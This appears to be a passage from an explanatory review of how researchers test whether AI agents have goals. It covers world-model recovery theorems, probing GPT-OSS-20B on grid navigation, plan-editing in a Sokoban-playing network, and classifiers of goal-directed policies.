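Friedman and Duede want researchers to ground claims about a model's inner states in its behaviour. A goal in the outcome-representing sense requires information about what actions lead to. Under certain conditions, an observer can prove from an agent's choices alone that it has this information, but researchers usually have to look inside the agent to find out whether it uses the information when it chooses.

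### Recovering a world model from choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. They define this world model as an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent receives its goal as part of its input, so an observer can give it one goal after another. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence.

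The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its probabilities stay fixed, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the whole state and does not choose at random.
- For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

An observer can then estimate any transition probability P with an error of at most

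√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For example, if P is 0.7 and the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as a perfect one, the error is at most 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. Even a very unreliable agent's behaviour gives accurate estimates of the probabilities if its goals are deep enough.

The method offers the agent bets. Suppose a step across an icy square succeeds 70% of the time. The observer gives the agent the goal of pressing a red or blue button, then attempting to cross the ice ten times, returning after each attempt. If it pressed red, it must succeed at most k times, and if it pressed blue, more than k times. When k is 6, blue has a 65% chance of winning, so a perfect agent presses blue. When k is 7, red has a 62% chance of winning, so it presses red. From the switch at 7, the observer estimates the probability of a successful step as (7 − 0.5)/10 = 0.65. With 100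 attempts, the switch would come at 70 and the estimate would be 0.695.

An agent that succeeds only half as often as a perfect one may press the wrong button when the two bets are close. In the example with ten crossings, it could switch anywhere from 6 to 8, so the estimate would lie between 0.55 and 0.75.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments they see only in part. For the theorem to apply, an agent that randomises has to succeed more than half as often as a perfect one. This is because, in the bets, an agent that tossed a coin to pick a button and then did its best would win half the time however slippery the ice was, so its choices would reveal nothing about the ice. Cifuentes also proves that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

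### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not extend to short-sighted agents, which care only about the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to produce an outcome, but not how likely that outcome is. If all its actions had the same effects, any choice would be perfect, whether the outcome followed 1% of the time or 99%. Richens and colleagues prove that a short-sighted agent's choices, even if perfect, cannot be used to narrow down these probabilities.

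It also does not cover an agent that has learned a single task. The CoinRun agent did not take goals as input, so an observer could not have offered it bets. The agent may or may not have contained a world model.

Even for a general agent, Richens and colleagues prove only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. By offering the same bets, an observer could recover a world model from an enormous table that lists the right move for every goal and every history, although an agent using that table would only be looking up moves. The theorem therefore does not establish that an agent has a goal in the sense of representing an outcome.

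Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. For goals with a depth setting of 100, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.156 for the least experienced agents to 0.032 for the most experienced. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the third assumption. But the researchers had built these agents with an explicit world model and a planner, so the experiment doesn't test whether agents without a built-in model acquire one, only whether the method can recover a model.

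The recovered model also describes the real environment, which may differ from what the agent believes. If an observer instead assumes that the agent acts nearly optimally given its own beliefs, the same method recovers those beliefs. An agent with false beliefs could fail often and still choose its actions for the sake of the goal.

### A language model on a grid

Arghal and colleagues looked for mistaken beliefs of this kind in GPT-OSS-20B, the language model that fetched useless keys. The model saw each grid as text, with one symbol per square, and reasoned in writing before each move. The main experiment had no keys. It used five grid sizes, from 7×7 to 15×15, and six wall densities, from open rooms to mazes without loops. The model attempted ten grids for each combination of size and density, ten times each.

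The share of moves that lay on a shortest route fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% in open rooms to 66.6% in mazes. The researchers then rotated, reflected or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal, but none of these changes made a statistically significant difference. This is evidence against simple habits of direction, because an agent with a habit of moving right would have done worse on reflected grids.

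The model was less robust to irrelevant objects. It made detours to useless keys, and it reached the goal less often when one of two equally short routes contained a key (71.4%, versus 75.5% without the key). Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress.

### Decoding a map and a plan

Researchers often look for beliefs with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes its input. Arghal and colleagues recorded activations at three points in the text just before the model started to reason and at three more just after it finished. Their probe used these activations and a square's coordinates to predict whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing.

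A probe with a hidden layer identified around 70% of squares correctly, and 75.7% on 11×11 grids. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, identified 39.1% on the same grids. Depending on grid size, the hidden-layer probe correctly labelled the goal square 83–99% of the time and the agent's square 72–100% of the time, but it blurred the map by giving neighbouring squares the same labels. Its best guesses for the two positions were less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids, but it often missed walls.

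Arghal and colleagues then checked the model's moves against the decoded map. On average, 82.5% of moves were optimal on that map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% would have been right on the decoded one. This figure was 88.4% in grids with few walls and 37.4% in mazes. They conclude that many apparent failures came from a faulty map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

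That is plausible, but the moves matched the real grid about 87% of the time on average, more often than they matched the decoded one. We would expect the opposite if the probe had captured exactly what the model believed. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to reducing a blurred map to a single position for the agent and for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps matched more moves than the real grid did, but extra candidates also give a move more chances to count as right.

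An unrelated map could also make some mistakes look sensible, because in an open room a randomly placed goal makes any given move correct nearly half the time. Comparing the 57.9% with the figure for maps decoded from other runs would be fairer.

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once.

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy before reasoning | Accuracy after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
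| Contents of a square | 75% | 60% |
| Next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |

Using activations from before the model reasoned, the probe predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of runs, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is easy to beat, since real routes often repeat the same move. From five moves onward, activations from before reasoning gave better predictions than those from afterwards. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model from a broad picture of the grid to the choice of its next move. A larger probe was no better overall, which makes it less likely that the probe was computing the routes itself.

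### Information that is present but unused

A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain some information, but not that the network uses it. Suppose a network has one unit that turns on when the goal is to the left, and another that turns on when a lamp is to the left. The network moves left when the lamp unit is on and right otherwise, and the goal unit has no effect on its moves. During training, the lamp always stood at the goal, so a probe that read the goal unit would perfectly predict both which side the goal was on and which way the network moved. But flipping the goal unit would not change the network's move, whereas flipping the lamp unit would reverse it.

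A probe may also work out part of the answer itself. The text of a grid contains the goal's position, so a powerful enough probe could find the goal from the text alone. Richens and colleagues note that it can be unclear whether a decoded world model belongs to the agent, the probe or both.

Arghal and colleagues also tested whether changing the model's activations would change its moves. They took activations from a grid in which the agent or the goal stood somewhere else and put them into the model's processing of the original grid. The model's choice of moves changed only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, and only in the text of the grid or just before the model wrote its move. Replacing every layer in the text of the grid is close to showing the model a different grid, so that result reveals little about an internal map. Changing a single layer at the markers around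 the reasoning, where the probes had found the map, had no effect.

The map at those points may be a by-product that the model never uses. The model may also keep the same information in several places, so changing one copy would not be enough. Arghal and colleagues leave the question open.

### Changing a plan in Sokoban

Researchers have better causal evidence for a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so looking ahead helps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network with no built-in world model, which they had trained for 250 million steps on puzzles with four boxes and four targets. Its memory has the same layout as the 8×8 board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers. The network updates this memory three times before each move.

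For each square, the probes predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if it ever would, and the direction in which the agent would next step onto it. Linear probes that read only the network's 32 numbers for a square did far better than probes that read the board itself, so the network had already computed most of what the predictions required. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

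These plans improved as the network computed. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plan matched its later behaviour better with each step. The agent began to solve extra puzzles after such a wait early in training, at about the stage when the researchers could first decode its plans well with probes.

Bush and colleagues then edited the agent's plans. They designed puzzles with a short route, which the agent would normally take, and a long one. They added the pattern that the probe associated with "never" to the agent's memory of squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they added patterns of similar strength from untrained probes.

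| Edited layer | Agent's route, plan patterns | Agent's route, random patterns | Box's route, plan patterns | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers edited only the start of the long route, but the agent followed it to the end. In their examples, the decoded plan also changed on squares they had not edited. Both results suggest that the edit changed a plan instead of triggering a single move. The agent still got every box to a target after the edit had steered it away from its usual route. We would expect this if it chose its moves for where they would take the boxes, and it is good evidence of a goal in the outcome-representing sense.

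Some of the evidence is weaker. Results with random patterns varied greatly between patterns, and the 200 puzzles of each type were rotations and reflections of just 25. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes from individual examples, such as one in which it started to plan a blocked route and then replaced it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simple version of Pac-Man and in a different type of network playing Sokoban. It is still unknown whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in a less orderly environment.

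The same kind of experiment could help show whether the recurrent network that Wang and colleagues trained on the two-step task is planning. If an experimenter changed the network's record of where a choice leads, a planner should switch its choice. A network that had only learned which character to choose after each result would have no such record.

### A classifier trained on examples of goals

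A more general method would recognise goal-directed agents without a separate study of each one. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) train classifiers to do this from three groups of example policies. They produce the first group by picking actions at random, and the second by assigning a reward to every state and finding policies that earn close to the maximum. For the third group, they reward only a few states, so a good policy has to look further ahead.

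A policy's score compares two of these methods. If half the training examples come from each, the score is

p / (1 − p),

where p is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the policy came from the more goal-directed method. For example, a policy with p = 0.8 scores 4, meaning that the more goal-directed method was four times as likely to produce it.

In small random environments, the most useful clue was whether a policy chose to stay where it was. Random policies did this more often than policies that pursued a reward. In a game in which a taxi fetches a passenger and drops them off, Xu and Rivera took trained policies and changed 70 to 80 of their 500 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers' scores should have fallen but stayed roughly the same, apparently because the classifiers were measuring how often the taxi stayed put.

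Xu and Rivera also trained versions of the language model Llama 2 on maths problems. One version learned from every token in each text, and another from one random token per text. A classifier that read the models' activations could distinguish the two kinds of training, even in models trained on a different set of problems. It placed models that had learned from ten tokens per text between the two.

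This shows that the two kinds of training leave recognisable traces, but not that a model trained on single tokens pursues a goal more than the others do. The researchers chose the labels by analogy with their policies for sparse rewards, so the classifier reflects their view of which examples have goals. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that it is circular to assume that a certain kind of training produces goal-directed policies when that is the hypothesis they want to test. Agents like the Sokoban player could provide an independent check, since the evidence for their planning does not depend on how anyone labelled their training.

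### Does a goal need an inner state?

Interpretationists think a goal attribution can be true whatever researchers find inside the agent, as long as it accounts for the agent's behaviour well enough. People were right about what their friends and dogs wanted long before anyone could examine a brain. Very different mechanisms can also produce the same pattern of behaviour. A goal could be spread throughout a network, so failing to find it proves little. Xu and Rivera point out that researchers have only preliminary definitions even of a "feature" in a neural network, which is a simpler notion than a goal.

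Decision theory seems to support this view. Leonard Savage proved that an agent whose preferences obey certain rules of rationality behaves as if it had a particular set of beliefs and maximised expected utility. Richens and colleagues object that such beliefs may have nothing to do with what the agent has learned, since an observer can fit beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts at random. An interpretationist can answer that such an attribution fails anyway, because it predicts a random agent's actions no better than chance.

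The harder case is a planner and an enormous lookup table that make the same move in every possible situation, so no behavioural test could tell them apart. Interpretationists would attribute the same goals to both, but only the planner has a goal in the sense of representing an outcome. No real network could be such a table, because the number of possible goals grows too fast with depth for a network to store a separate answer for each. A real agent that relies on stored answers will eventually meet a situation they do not cover.

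Interpretationists have a reason to look inside agents too, because inner states can help predict behaviour that nobody has observed yet. An observer who can read the Sokoban agent's plan can often tell where it will push a box before it moves. For an interpretationist, the plan is evidence about the agent's behaviour, and that behaviour makes the goal attribution true.

The two views would lead to different conclusions about GPT-OSS-20B if a thorough search of the model found that no information about where its moves lead affects its choices. An interpretationist could still say that the model is trying to reach the goal square, as long as that description continued to predict its moves on rotated and reflected grids. Someone who meant that the model chooses each move because it expects the move to lead to that square would have to withdraw the claim.
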